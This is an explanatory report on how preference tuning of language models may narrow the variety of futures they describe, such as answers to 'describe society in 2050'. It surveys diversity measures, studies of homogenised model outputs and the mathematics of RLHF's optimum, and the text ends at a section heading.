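# Preference tuning and the range of futures that generative models depict

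## How models are tuned, and what it means to depict possible futures

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, pictures or other media in answer to a request. The best known are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers first train a language model to predict a very large body of text. They then tune it in further rounds, including preference tuning, which trains the model on the choices of people who compare answers and pick the one they like better. Preference tuning did much to make chat assistants popular. Critics suspect that it also makes answers more alike, so that people who ask about the future see too few of the possible futures.

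Suppose someone sends a model the request "describe society in 2050" a hundred times, each time in a new conversation. Hardly any two answers will have the same wording, but ninety of them might describe much the same place, a clean city with driverless buses, AI tutors and a short working week, while the other ten split between a return to village life and a surveillance state. Those hundred answers are narrow because they contain few distinct societies and because most of them describe the same one. Ten societies that appear in ten answers each make a broad set, but if one appears in ninety-one answers and the others in one each, most readers will never see the other nine. Narrowing means a loss of variety, so a narrow set of answers isn't evidence of it without a comparison, usually with the same model before tuning.

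### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

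So a model amounts to a probability distribution over continuations. It assigns some probability to every essay about 2050 that anyone could write, though nearly always a tiny one. The hundred answers are a hundred draws from this distribution, and tuning changes the distribution.

The software generates an answer by sampling, which means picking the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each pick. The software raises each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to one. For example, if a single word decides what sort of society an answer describes, the model might give "prosperous" 60 per cent, "divided" 30 and "ruined" 10 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 those figures become roughly 78, 20 and 2, and at 2 they become 47, 33 and 19. Close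 to zero, "prosperous" comes up almost every time. Temperature changes the spread of the probabilities but not their ranking. High temperatures also make nonsensical tokens more likely, and if the temperature is high enough the text becomes incoherent.

Users cannot always set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature and two related settings. According to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one GPT-5 model accepts only the default value of 1. Users who want more variety from such models have to change the wording of their requests.

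A model with only this first training is called a base model, and it continues text rather than answering questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on tuning, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may follow with "What is the capital of Germany?" because quiz questions usually come in lists. Similarly, "describe society in 2050" might lead to more essay titles, part of a syllabus or a blog post. Some of a base model's variety is therefore useless to someone who wants an answer, and a fair comparison of models before and after tuning has to exclude it.

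Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), teaches a model to answer requests. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to predict the answers. As Lambert explains, the training objective is the same as in pretraining, and the main change is in the data. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later ones, used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million, most of them generated by other models. The examples are meant to teach the form of an answer, but the model can also pick up their content. If the few that touch on the future all describe one sort of future, the model can learn to do the same.

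Preference tuning comes next. For most requests there are many acceptable answers, and people find it easier to choose between two than to write the ideal one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers gather such choices and fit a second model, the reward model, that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

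P(A beats B) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred, while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The training objective also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's distribution moves away from its starting point.

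RLHF takes a lot of computation. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that the largest InstructGPT model required 4.9 petaflop/s-days for instruction tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains the model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference.

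RLHF and DPO are both meant to teach the model qualities that people recognise but cannot easily write down, such as warmth, tact and a clear layout. Suppose a rater compares two accounts of 2050, one hopeful and tidy, the other bleak and rambling. The rater picks the first, perhaps because it is tidy. The training data record only the choice, so training can reinforce hopefulness as much as tidiness. Nobody asks the rater which future is more likely, or whether a hundred answers would cover the range of possible futures. Each answer is scored separately, with no credit for differing from the others.

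The newest of the common stages is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores the model's answers. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, and the reward is 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. RLVR is meant to improve models at mathematics, programming and other work with checkable results. No program can check a description of 2050, so this stage does not grade such descriptions. However, it does change the weights that produce them, and experiments are needed to determine whether that affects their variety.

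Verma says that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers teaches judgment. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models, describes this sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR. Other recipes differ. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares versions of an open model tuned with DPO, with reinforcement learning, and with both. Lambert describes 2026 recipes that train separate specialists, nine for the Chinese model Kimi K3, and then merge their skills into one model. Because "tuning" covers several procedures, comparing a base model with the finished product can reveal a loss of variety but cannot by itself show which stage caused it.

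Developers intend some loss. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that tuning is meant to make desirable behaviour reliable and undesirable behaviour rare, and that the same pressure can make legitimate alternatives less likely. Losing a syllabus or an incoherent rant from the hundred answers harms nobody, but losing a well-argued account of a poorer, more equal society may harm someone.

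### Possible, probable and preferable futures

Whether a narrow set of answers is a fault depends on the question. Futures studies, the academic and professional field that examines how people think about the future, has terms for distinguishing such questions. *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios* explains that practitioners speak of "futures" in the plural because they start from the idea that many alternative futures exist. They commonly sort these into possible futures (what could happen), probable futures (what is likely to happen) and preferable futures (what someone wants to happen). *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) cites *The Futures Field* (Amara, 1974) as one of the early sources for these three classes.

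Voros uses a finer scheme. "Possible" futures might happen given knowledge that nobody has yet, "plausible" ones could happen on present understanding, and "probable" ones are likely on present trends. One of these is the single "projected" future, the continuation of business as usual. Preferable futures can fall into any of these categories. People make all of these judgments in the present, and the judgments change over time. The 1969 Moon landing, for example, passed through most of the categories as it went from preposterous to historical fact.

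When a model is asked what is probable, such as what share of the world's people will live in cities in 2050, it should give the same well-founded estimate every time. Variation between answers would be noise, and the model should express its uncertainty within each answer, as a range or a probability. However, suppose the likeliest future has a 60 per cent chance. A model that describes this future every time gives a correct answer to "what is most likely?", but a reader who took a hundred such descriptions as a guide to the odds would think that future certain.

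Questions about possible futures call for a range of answers. A water authority testing a reservoir against the conditions of 2050 needs to consider drought, a shrinking population and a sudden influx of people. A hundred careful accounts of only one of these scenarios are a bad answer, however likely it is. For preferable futures, the difficulty is deciding whose preferences count. A monastery, a trade union and a software firm may want different societies, so repeating one ideal leaves out what most of them want.

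*Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to methods in the field, likewise sorts studies by whether they address what will happen, what can happen, or how a given target can be reached. The prompt "Describe society in 2050" does not specify which of these is wanted. A critic who calls the hundred answers too narrow is probably reading it as a question about what can happen, while a defender who calls them sensible is probably reading it as a request for a forecast, so both could be right.

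### Narrowing, tilt and steerability

Narrowing is easy to confuse with tilt, which is a shift of the answers in one direction. Suppose an untuned model describes ten kinds of society in 2050 equally often, five pleasant and five grim. If tuning leaves one pleasant kind and one grim kind, each with half the answers, the model has narrowed from ten kinds to two, but its answers are no more optimistic overall. If tuning instead replaces the five grim kinds with five new pleasant ones, the model has tilted without narrowing. Tilt and narrowing often occur together, since a model can drop its grim futures without replacing them. A study that finds more optimism after tuning has shown tilt, but it would also need to count the kinds of society described to show narrowing.

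Variety within one model also differs from variety across models. One company's model might always describe a solar-powered city in 2050 while another's always describes a network of farming towns, so each model is narrow but users can choose between them. Five companies' models could instead each describe the same ten societies, in which case every model is varied but users gain nothing by switching. Someone who asks a single model once sees only one future, however varied the model is. The effect of variety within a model appears across many users, since a thousand people who each ask once may receive a thousand copies of one society or a wide assortment.

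The examples so far concern a model's default, which is what it produces when the request specifies no perspective. Steerability is how faithfully it takes up a perspective when told to. Dierking and colleagues illustrate the difference with recipes: an assistant may suggest a dish with animal products by default, provided that it switches once it learns that the user is vegan. They stress that neither property determines the other, so a model can favour one view by default and still be fully steerable. Asked neutrally about 2050, for example, a model might always describe a secular, high-tech city. If it is then told to describe the society that a devout farming community hopes for, a steerable model might give a convincing account, while a model that has lost the ability to depict that alternative might produce the same city with a chapel in it. Steering mainly helps people who already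 have an alternative in mind, because a person who has never thought of such a community will not ask for it.

### The chain behind the worry

Futures studies has a term for what the hundred answers contain. An image of the future, in a definition by Wendell Bell and James Mau that Lantta (2025), in *ChatGPT, describe the future in 2050*, adopts, is "an expectation about the state of things to come at some future time". Lantta, whose work is a master's thesis at the University of Turku, argues that the futures people imagine influence the futures they strive for, and expects chatbots to shape more and more of that imagining. Joined to the suspicion about tuning, this gives a chain of four claims:

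1. Tuning narrows what models produce.
2. The narrowing reaches the futures that models depict.
3. People see those depictions.
4. People's own ideas about the future narrow as a result.

Each link needs its own evidence, and good evidence for one does little to support the next. If each of the four links has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 24 per cent chance.

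To show that tuning narrows the range of futures a model depicts, researchers have to compare the same model before and after tuning, ideally at each stage. A survey of finished models can't show this, because their answers might be narrow as a result of the text they were first trained on. That would still be bad for readers, but tuning would not be the cause, and the remedy would be different.

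Assessing the second link requires examining the societies that models describe, as well as the wording. Tuned models could use fewer phrases and still describe as many kinds of society as before. They could also describe a single society in varied prose, which a measure of wording would score as diverse.

Evidence for the third link has to come from actual use. The relevant facts are how many people ask models about the future, whether they accept the first answer or request others, and how often they read model-written futures secondhand, for example in a planning document or a school essay.

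Testing the fourth link requires experiments on people. These should test whether readers of model-written futures end up with fewer ideas than they would have had from their usual sources, since news stories and films also repeat themselves. Experimenters must also measure the variety of ideas across whole groups, because each reader could come away with more ideas than before while the readers' ideas became more alike.

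## Surveys of deployed models and how variety is measured

To test whether tuning narrows what models produce, researchers need to measure how varied a set of answers is. There are several ways to do this, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same answers. Suppose a model writes twenty stories about life in 2050. Sixteen take place in a prosperous city under a benign government, two in a surveillance state, one in a self-governing village and one on a flooded coast where people live on boats.

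### Five measures and their blind spots

The simplest measure counts distinct word sequences. A researcher lists every run of, say, three consecutive words in the twenty stories and divides the number of different runs by the total number. A ratio near 1 means that the stories rarely repeat each other's wording. The ratio is easy to compute and check, but it measures only wording. "Trams glide past rooftop gardens" and "quiet buses roll beneath planted terraces" have no words in common but describe much the same street, so sixteen well-paraphrased versions of one city would count as varied. The ratio also tends to fall as texts get longer, because common phrases recur, which biases it against models that write at length.

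Embeddings are meant to get past wording. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual comparison is the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two texts' vectors equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Twenty stories make 190 pairs, and researchers often report the average similarity over all of them. But similarity also reflects other things the texts share, such as topic, language, length and tone. Two stories about quite different societies might score 0.7 simply because both are short stories about 2050. The average also hides how the stories are grouped. If stories of the same kind score 0.9 and stories of different kinds score 0.7, the twenty stories could average about 0.83, the same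 as twenty mild variations on one story in which every pair scores 0.83.

The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng proposed in 2022, turns pairwise similarities into something like a count of distinct texts. The researcher puts the similarities in a square table with ones on the diagonal, divides every entry by the number of texts, and computes the table's eigenvalues. These add up to one and show how the variation is spread over independent directions. The score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy, a standard measure of spread. Two identical texts score 1, two wholly dissimilar ones score 2, and two with a similarity of 0.8 score about 1.4. The score depends on how similarity is measured. If stories of the same kind have a similarity of 1 and stories of different kinds 0, the twenty stories score 2.0. If stories of different kinds have a similarity of 0.7 because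 they share a topic, the same twenty stories score 1.5.

Another approach uses an inference classifier, a model trained to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A typical score adds a point for each pair of answers that contradict each other and subtracts one for each pair in which one answer implies the other. This can detect differences that embeddings obscure, such as the one between "everyone votes on every law" and "nobody votes on any law", which share a topic and similar wording but contradict each other. However, stories can also contradict each other on minor details, such as whether the mayor is forty or sixty. The village and the surveillance state could exist in the same world, so a classifier might not label them as contradictory.

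The effective number starts from kinds instead of pairs. Someone sorts the answers, works out the share p of each kind, and computes

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where the sum runs over the kinds and −Σ p ln p is the Shannon entropy. The shares of the four societies are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Their terms come to about 0.18, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.15, the entropy is about 0.71, and the effective number is about 2.0. Ten stories about the prosperous city and ten about the surveillance state would also give 2. Yet a user who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of getting the city in the first case and a 50 per cent chance in the second, and in the second case nobody ever sees the village. Anyone who reports an effective number should therefore report the shares as well. The number of answers matters too: a society that the model describes 1 per cent of the time will be missing from a set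 of twenty stories about 82 per cent of the time.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) compares such measures with human judgment. Eleven people looked at 105 pairs of answers from GPT-4o and said whether the two answers in each pair were meaningfully different. The correlation with the majority verdict was 0.63 for a measure of shared vocabulary, 0.78 for embeddings, and 0.90 to 0.94 for language models acting as judges when their instructions specified which differences mattered for the type of request. For creative writing, the category closest to stories about 2050, the judges did no better on the whole than embeddings (0.67 to 0.87, against 0.79). That result rests on only 15 pairs, but it is a reason not to treat any of these measures as a settled way to tell how many different futures a set of stories contains.

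### The Artificial Hivemind

Most of the debate about deployed models concerns *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which used cosine similarity to compare more than 70 of them. The researchers extracted 26,070 open-ended requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and chose 100 for the main tests. The requests included a motto for a self-help page, a birthday message for a colleague and "Write a metaphor involving time". Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1. The software chose only among the most likely tokens that together held 90 per cent of the probability, a common setting that itself excludes some of the rarest continuations.

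Single models gave very similar answers when a request was repeated. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8, whereas randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Rewording the request made little difference. In a test of 42 models, average similarity was 0.82 for answers to the same wording and 0.78 for answers to different wordings. Jiang and colleagues also asked people how many reasonable answers each request allowed. Answers were only slightly more varied for requests that at least one person thought had more than twenty, with an average similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the rest.

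Different models also resembled each other, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.81, and both used phrases such as "sleek, without compromising" in advertisements for phone cases. Two models produced the same motto word for word, but both were from Alibaba's Qwen family, so this is weaker evidence of agreement across companies. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 most alike, which came from about eight models on average. In their best-known example, the 25 models' metaphors for time seemed to form two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a small one around "time is a weaver".

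Jiang and colleagues classed 22 per cent of the requests in the wider collection as speculative or hypothetical, including one about how AI will change human relationships in 50 years. But the headline figures pool all 100 test requests, such as those for mottos and birthday messages, with no separate result for those about the future.

### What the re-evaluation left standing

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues retested the main claims. They collected 9,000 metaphors on twelve topics from 15 newer models and reanalysed answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models.

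The new data did not support the two clusters, which had appeared in a plot that reduced each embedding to two dimensions. Two dimensions captured only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation in the new data, and three clustering methods found more than two groups for every topic. On the original models' time metaphors, two of the methods found four or five groups and the third found more than forty. Such a large disagreement suggests that none of these methods reliably counts ideas.

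Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the comparisons more directly, by having a language model read each of their 750 new time metaphors and record what it compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, followed by a sculptor (18.4 per cent), a pickpocket (16.4) and a weaver (13.6). These add up to more than 100 because 132 answers offered a choice of several metaphors. Those answers also raise the effective number, which was 6.2 for all the comparisons but 1.9 for the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor. The river had 85 per cent of those 617 and many small alternatives had the rest, so the figure of 1.9 does not mean that two metaphors were about equally common. In the original models' answers, the river appeared in 90 per cent and weaving in 3 per cent.

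The original description was therefore wrong, but the correct one is hardly more favourable to the models. One idea dominates their output, with a long tail of alternatives. The tail matters in practice because users might be able to draw out ideas that a model already produces occasionally. Schaeffer and colleagues report that changing the prompt raised measured variety. Time was also a convenient example of low variety, since it was among the least varied of the twelve topics.

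Their other main objection is that a similarity above 0.8 is poor evidence that two answers contain the same idea. Random pairs score only 0.1 to 0.2, but they can be about unrelated subjects, such as an advertisement for a new religion and an explanation of what would happen with twice as much oxygen in the air. Answers on the same topic will score higher than that. A better null comparison, meaning the similarity to expect if nothing had converged, uses answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs in two ways, by clustering and by having a language model label the ideas. The median similarity was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with labelling, and 32 and 20 per cent of the pairs, respectively, scored above 0.8.

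Some of the effect survives. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61 per cent of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But people sometimes repeat ideas too, so their answers should also show a gap of this sort. Until someone measures that gap, the size of the one in models means little.

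Jiang and colleagues had no human answers to compare with. The metaphor "time is a river" goes back at least to Heraclitus, so a model that keeps using it may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small online pilot, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The figure of eight models among the 50 most similar answers also lacks a human baseline. It would be one if each model had its own distinct style and about 22 if the models were interchangeable, but nobody knows what it would be for 25 independent human writers.

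The core observation of *Artificial Hivemind* still holds. A model that answers the same open-ended request many times often repeats one answer, and other models often repeat the same one. The newer models are no better, with an average within-model similarity of 0.805, in line with the original report. However, the similarity scores overstated how much the answers converged on the same ideas, and they could not show that models are narrower than people.

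### Comparisons with human answers

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, measured variety by counting exact matches instead of using embeddings. He gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each. Oak made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees, and hammer made up 95 per cent for tools. The most common word made up at least 80 per cent of the answers in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58 per cent in the median category. When the request was "Pick a word", 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity".

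The one-word limit can't easily explain this, because oak still came first in 95 per cent of the replies without it. Word frequency doesn't explain it either. If models had picked from the same answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in ordinary text, the top answers would have averaged 12 per cent instead of 63 per cent.

Parikh also scored each model by surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability of its answer among all the other models' answers. Each extra bit means that the other models are half as likely to give that answer. Averages ranged from 1.0 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.3 for Microsoft's Phi-4, so some models answer much more conventionally than others. But models that avoid the most common answer tend to choose the same alternative. Among condiment answers other than ketchup, 91 per cent were mustard. In an earlier round with 44 models, asking for "an unusual fruit"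 produced durian 44 per cent of the time and rambutan 34 per cent. If requests about society work in the same way, asking for an unusual future might mostly produce one standard unusual future, but one-word answers can't establish that.

For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with published surveys in which American students listed examples of a category, using each student's first answer. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20. The top answer averaged 69 per cent of responses for the models and 36 per cent for the students. Oak, for example, made up 95 per cent of the models' answers in its category and 31 per cent of the students'. Pooling eight answers from each model might have distorted the comparison, so Parikh also gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with complete human data. The effective number of answers was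 then 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

The comparison is imperfect because the students were writing lists around 2004 and the shared categories tend to have one obvious example, which may widen the gap. The clearest exception is the country category, where 66 per cent of the students wrote the United States, which the models named only twice in 820 answers. Local knowledge and loyalties make people predictable too, but on different questions from the models.

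In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. Their main comparison used seven models from different companies. The first test asks for creative uses of everyday objects such as a fork or a pair of trousers, the second for a chain of up to twenty associations from a starting word, and the third for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. They measured variability as one minus the cosine similarity between the answers of different people or different models, so higher numbers mean more variety.

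| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uses for objects | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chains of associations | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were at least as creative as people. On the object test, the average originality score was 0.711 for models and 0.696 for people. A user who sees one good list of uses for a fork cannot tell that other models are giving other users much the same list.

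This design addresses much of the objection to *Artificial Hivemind* because the people and the models responded to the same requests, so a common topic raises the similarity in both groups. A shared writing style could still make the models look more alike than their ideas are, so Wenger and Kenett also compared only one-word uses. The average distance rose to 0.708 for the models and 0.850 for the people, roughly halving the gap. This suggests that form may account for a good part of the original difference, though one-word uses may also express different sorts of ideas than longer answers do. The remaining gap is still large by the usual statistical standards.

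Online participants can cheat by asking a chatbot, but that would make the human answers more alike and narrow the gap. Wenger and Kenett also checked their human data against earlier studies, most of them from before chatbots were common, and found broadly similar variability.

Telling the models to be bold and original and promising $200 for the highest score raised their distance on the object test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure. Wenger and Kenett published a later version of the work as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026). Dolan reports in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (2026) that Wenger and Kenett also tried higher temperatures, which made the answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish.

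None of these surveys prompts models to describe a society. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of techniques for getting more original ideas out of models, comes a little closer. Different models proposed similar solutions, which leaned heavily towards digital and technological innovation. In this report's terms, that would be tilt as well as similarity. If the same lean affects stories about 2050, they will have plenty of new devices and fewer new forms of property, family or government.

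### How much variety, and in what?

How much variety is desirable, and of what kind, depends on the request. Jain and colleagues divide requests into eight types and specify which differences a user would care about for each. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, so the answers should not vary, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many. A mathematics problem has one solution but perhaps several ways of reaching it. An explanation of why Isaac Newton is famous can emphasise different facts without changing any of them. For creative writing, users would care about differences in things like plot and setting, and for advice, about differences in point of view.

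Ignoring these distinctions can do harm. When Jain and colleagues applied general methods for increasing variety to questions with one right answer, the models gave on average two different answers, at least one of which had to be wrong. Using a single variety score for population forecasts and short stories set in 2050 would reward a model for unreliable forecasts.

Measuring variety requires deciding which differences count, even for one type of request. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that diversity has no definite meaning without a context, and that the people affected should decide which differences matter and how to score them. Using those criteria, a researcher can then compute what is normal for a model and how far each answer departs from it.

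Rios-Sialer gives the example of love stories about a nurse written by Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the opening didn't specify the nurse's gender, the model by default wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse male, the model wrote about same-sex couples more often. Someone who compared only the stories' settings or vocabulary could have found plenty of variety and missed this pattern.

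The twenty stories of 2050 have an effective number of 2.0 when sorted by how people live and who governs them. If all twenty societies run on solar power, the effective number is 1 when the stories are sorted by energy source. It might be 15 when they are sorted by the main character's occupation. A trade unionist might sort them by who owns the machines, which could give yet another number. Each figure can be correct, but it measures variety only in the feature used for sorting.

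Given this freedom, critics who try enough ways of sorting the answers will probably find one that makes a model look narrow, and developers one that makes it look varied. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the categories before reading the answers, much as Schaeffer and colleagues fixed their twelve topics before collecting any data. Publishing the answers also helps, because people who care about other differences can then sort them again.

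### Why surveys cannot show that tuning is the cause

All of this evidence about similarity comes from models that companies had already tuned, so it cannot show that tuning made their answers alike. Dolan notes this limit in Wenger and Kenett's study, and Jiang and colleagues say that they did not establish a cause and that they plan to test base models.

Models could also be similar for several other reasons. Wenger told Dolan that most current models learn from roughly the same internet text, which could make them similar before any tuning. Companies also train models on text that other models wrote, which can spread one model's patterns to competing models. Some of the effect may come from how companies run a finished model. Parikh found that 22 of 25 models gave more conventional answers with their default reasoning setting than with reasoning switched off, a change that involves no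 training.

Some patterns suggest that tuning reduces variety. In Parikh's census, models that small developers had tuned to play characters averaged 2.5 bits of surprisal, compared with 1.5 for the leading American companies' models, which are generally tuned much more heavily. But the two groups of models also differ in size, age and training data. Jiang and colleagues found a possible mechanism. They had 25 people rate each of several answers to the same request, and found that reward models, which supply the scores in RLHF, agreed less well with people when the answers were of similar quality. A reward model might therefore prefer one of several equally good answers for no good reason, and training could then favour that answer. The finding does not establish whether this happened to any deployed model.

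The most suggestive comparison in the census is between two versions of DeepSeek built on the same base model. V3-0324 scored 1.6 bits and V3.2 scored 3.2, which made the later version one of the least conventional models in the survey. Because the two share a base model, Parikh attributes the difference to later training. Such training can evidently have a large effect on how conventional a model is, and newer versions are not necessarily narrower. But the two scores do not show how varied the base model was, so tuning may have narrowed both versions or only one of them.

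## Theory of why tuning on preferences concentrates outputs

Surveys of finished models cannot isolate the effect of tuning, but researchers can predict some of it mathematically. The objective that RLHF maximises has an exact optimum, so they can work out what a perfectly tuned model would produce without training one. Under common settings, its outputs would be less varied than those of the model it started from, and more one-sided than the preferences of the raters who judged its answers.

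### The objective and its optimum

RLHF looks for the distribution π over answers that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where π_base is the distribution at the start of this stage. In practice the starting model has usually been through instruction tuning, though theorists often call it the base model anyway. The KL term is the average of ln(π/π_base) over the tuned model's answers.

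The constant β is the inverse temperature. A high β means a weak penalty, so training can favour high rewards more strongly. Dierking and colleagues use β this way, but many papers use it for the weight of the penalty, which is 1/β in the formula above. A small β in those papers corresponds to a large β here.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from answer B to answer A cannot improve the objective, and neither can the reverse move. The extra reward must therefore equal the extra penalty, which gives

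ln(π(A) / π(B)) = ln(π_base(A) / π_base(B)) + β × (reward of A − reward of B)

In other words, tuning multiplies the base model's odds of A against B by exp(β × reward gap). The probability of any single answer y is

π(y) = π_base(y) × exp(β × reward of y) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. DPO has the same optimum.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that maximising reward without the KL penalty inevitably makes the model's distribution collapse. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of raters who prefer one answer to another by 51 to 49. The preferred answer gets a slightly higher reward, so a model that maximises only reward will always give it.

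### A 55-to-45 preference

Suppose a base model describes two kinds of society in 2050 equally often, one with today's institutions and better technology, and one with different institutions. Raters prefer the first kind in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual assumption about how raters choose, this implies a reward gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.20. If all answers of the same kind have the same reward, the optimum depends on β as follows.

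| β | Today's institutions | Different institutions | Effective number of kinds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 1.99 |
| 5 | 73% | 27% | 1.79 |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 1.44 |
| 20 | 98% | 2% | 1.09 |

The raters' opinions are the same in every row. Moving from an even split to 98:2 raises the average reward by about 0.10 and produces a KL divergence of about 0.60. With β = 1, the penalty for that move is 0.60, six times the gain, but with β = 20 it is only 0.03.

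If the base model produces both kinds equally often, tuning with a β of 1 reproduces the raters' split. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a rater chooses the first kind are exp(0.20). At the optimum, tuning multiplies the base model's odds, which are 1 in this case, by exp(β × 0.20). Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

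Raters chose between single answers, not between mixtures of answers, so it isn't obvious that a model should match the split in their choices, but they didn't choose a 98:2 mixture either.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that if the base model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum. The paper concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, the usual term for a model's concentration on a few kinds of answer. This seems to contradict the theory above, but the proof allows an answer's probability to be very small. At a β of 20, different institutions still have a probability of 1.8 per cent, and a set of twenty answers would miss them entirely about 70 per cent of the time.

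In practice, answers from the same perspective also differ in reward. Dierking and colleagues state that the example still holds if every answer from one perspective outscores every answer from the other by at least some gap. Tuning then multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring perspective by at least exp(β × gap). Usually the scores will overlap, since a vivid account of a society without private landlords can outscore a dull one of driverless buses. As β rises, the perspective with the single highest-scoring answer eventually receives nearly all the probability, even if its average score is lower.

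### Preference collapse

An evenly split base model is a convenient but unrealistic assumption. If the base model describes today's institutions 80 per cent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, and the raters' preference multiplies them by 1.22 at a β of 1. The tuned model then describes today's institutions 83 per cent of the time, or 97 per cent at a β of 10. If the base model instead describes different institutions 80 per cent of the time, the same preference raises the share for today's institutions from 20 per cent to 23 per cent at a β of 1, or to 65 per cent at a β of 10.

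Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias, because it persists even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. The tuned model matches the raters' split only if β is 1 and the base model gives all valid answers equal probability, which no pretrained model does. Stopping training early reduces the bias but cannot remove it, since the optimum itself is biased. Preference collapse is the extreme case, in which the base model favours one answer so strongly that the minority's preference almost disappears from the tuned model.

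To see how common this is, Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For most pairs, the starting model gave nearly all the probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because every additional token lowers the probability of a text.

This is weaker evidence about kinds of answer than about individual texts. A given long essay on a society of cooperatives may be a billion times less likely than a given short essay on smart cities, yet essays on cooperatives may still be common as a group because there are so many ways to write one. And if the base model never describes cooperatives, their absence after tuning shows only that tuning failed to add them.

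Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards entropy, so that the optimal model no longer depends on the base model and its outputs match the split among raters. When they tried this on OPT-1.3B, the model stopped writing natural language, and its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Most possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and the new term rewarded the model for spreading its answers over them. They then applied the term only to answers that the starting model gave at least a minimum probability. This produced readable text and reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 41 per cent for OPT-1.3B and 29 per cent for Llama-2-7B. As the failed attempt shows, it is hard to do without the base model, because the same probabilities that make its text coherent also contain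 its leanings about society.

### An optimum with few modes

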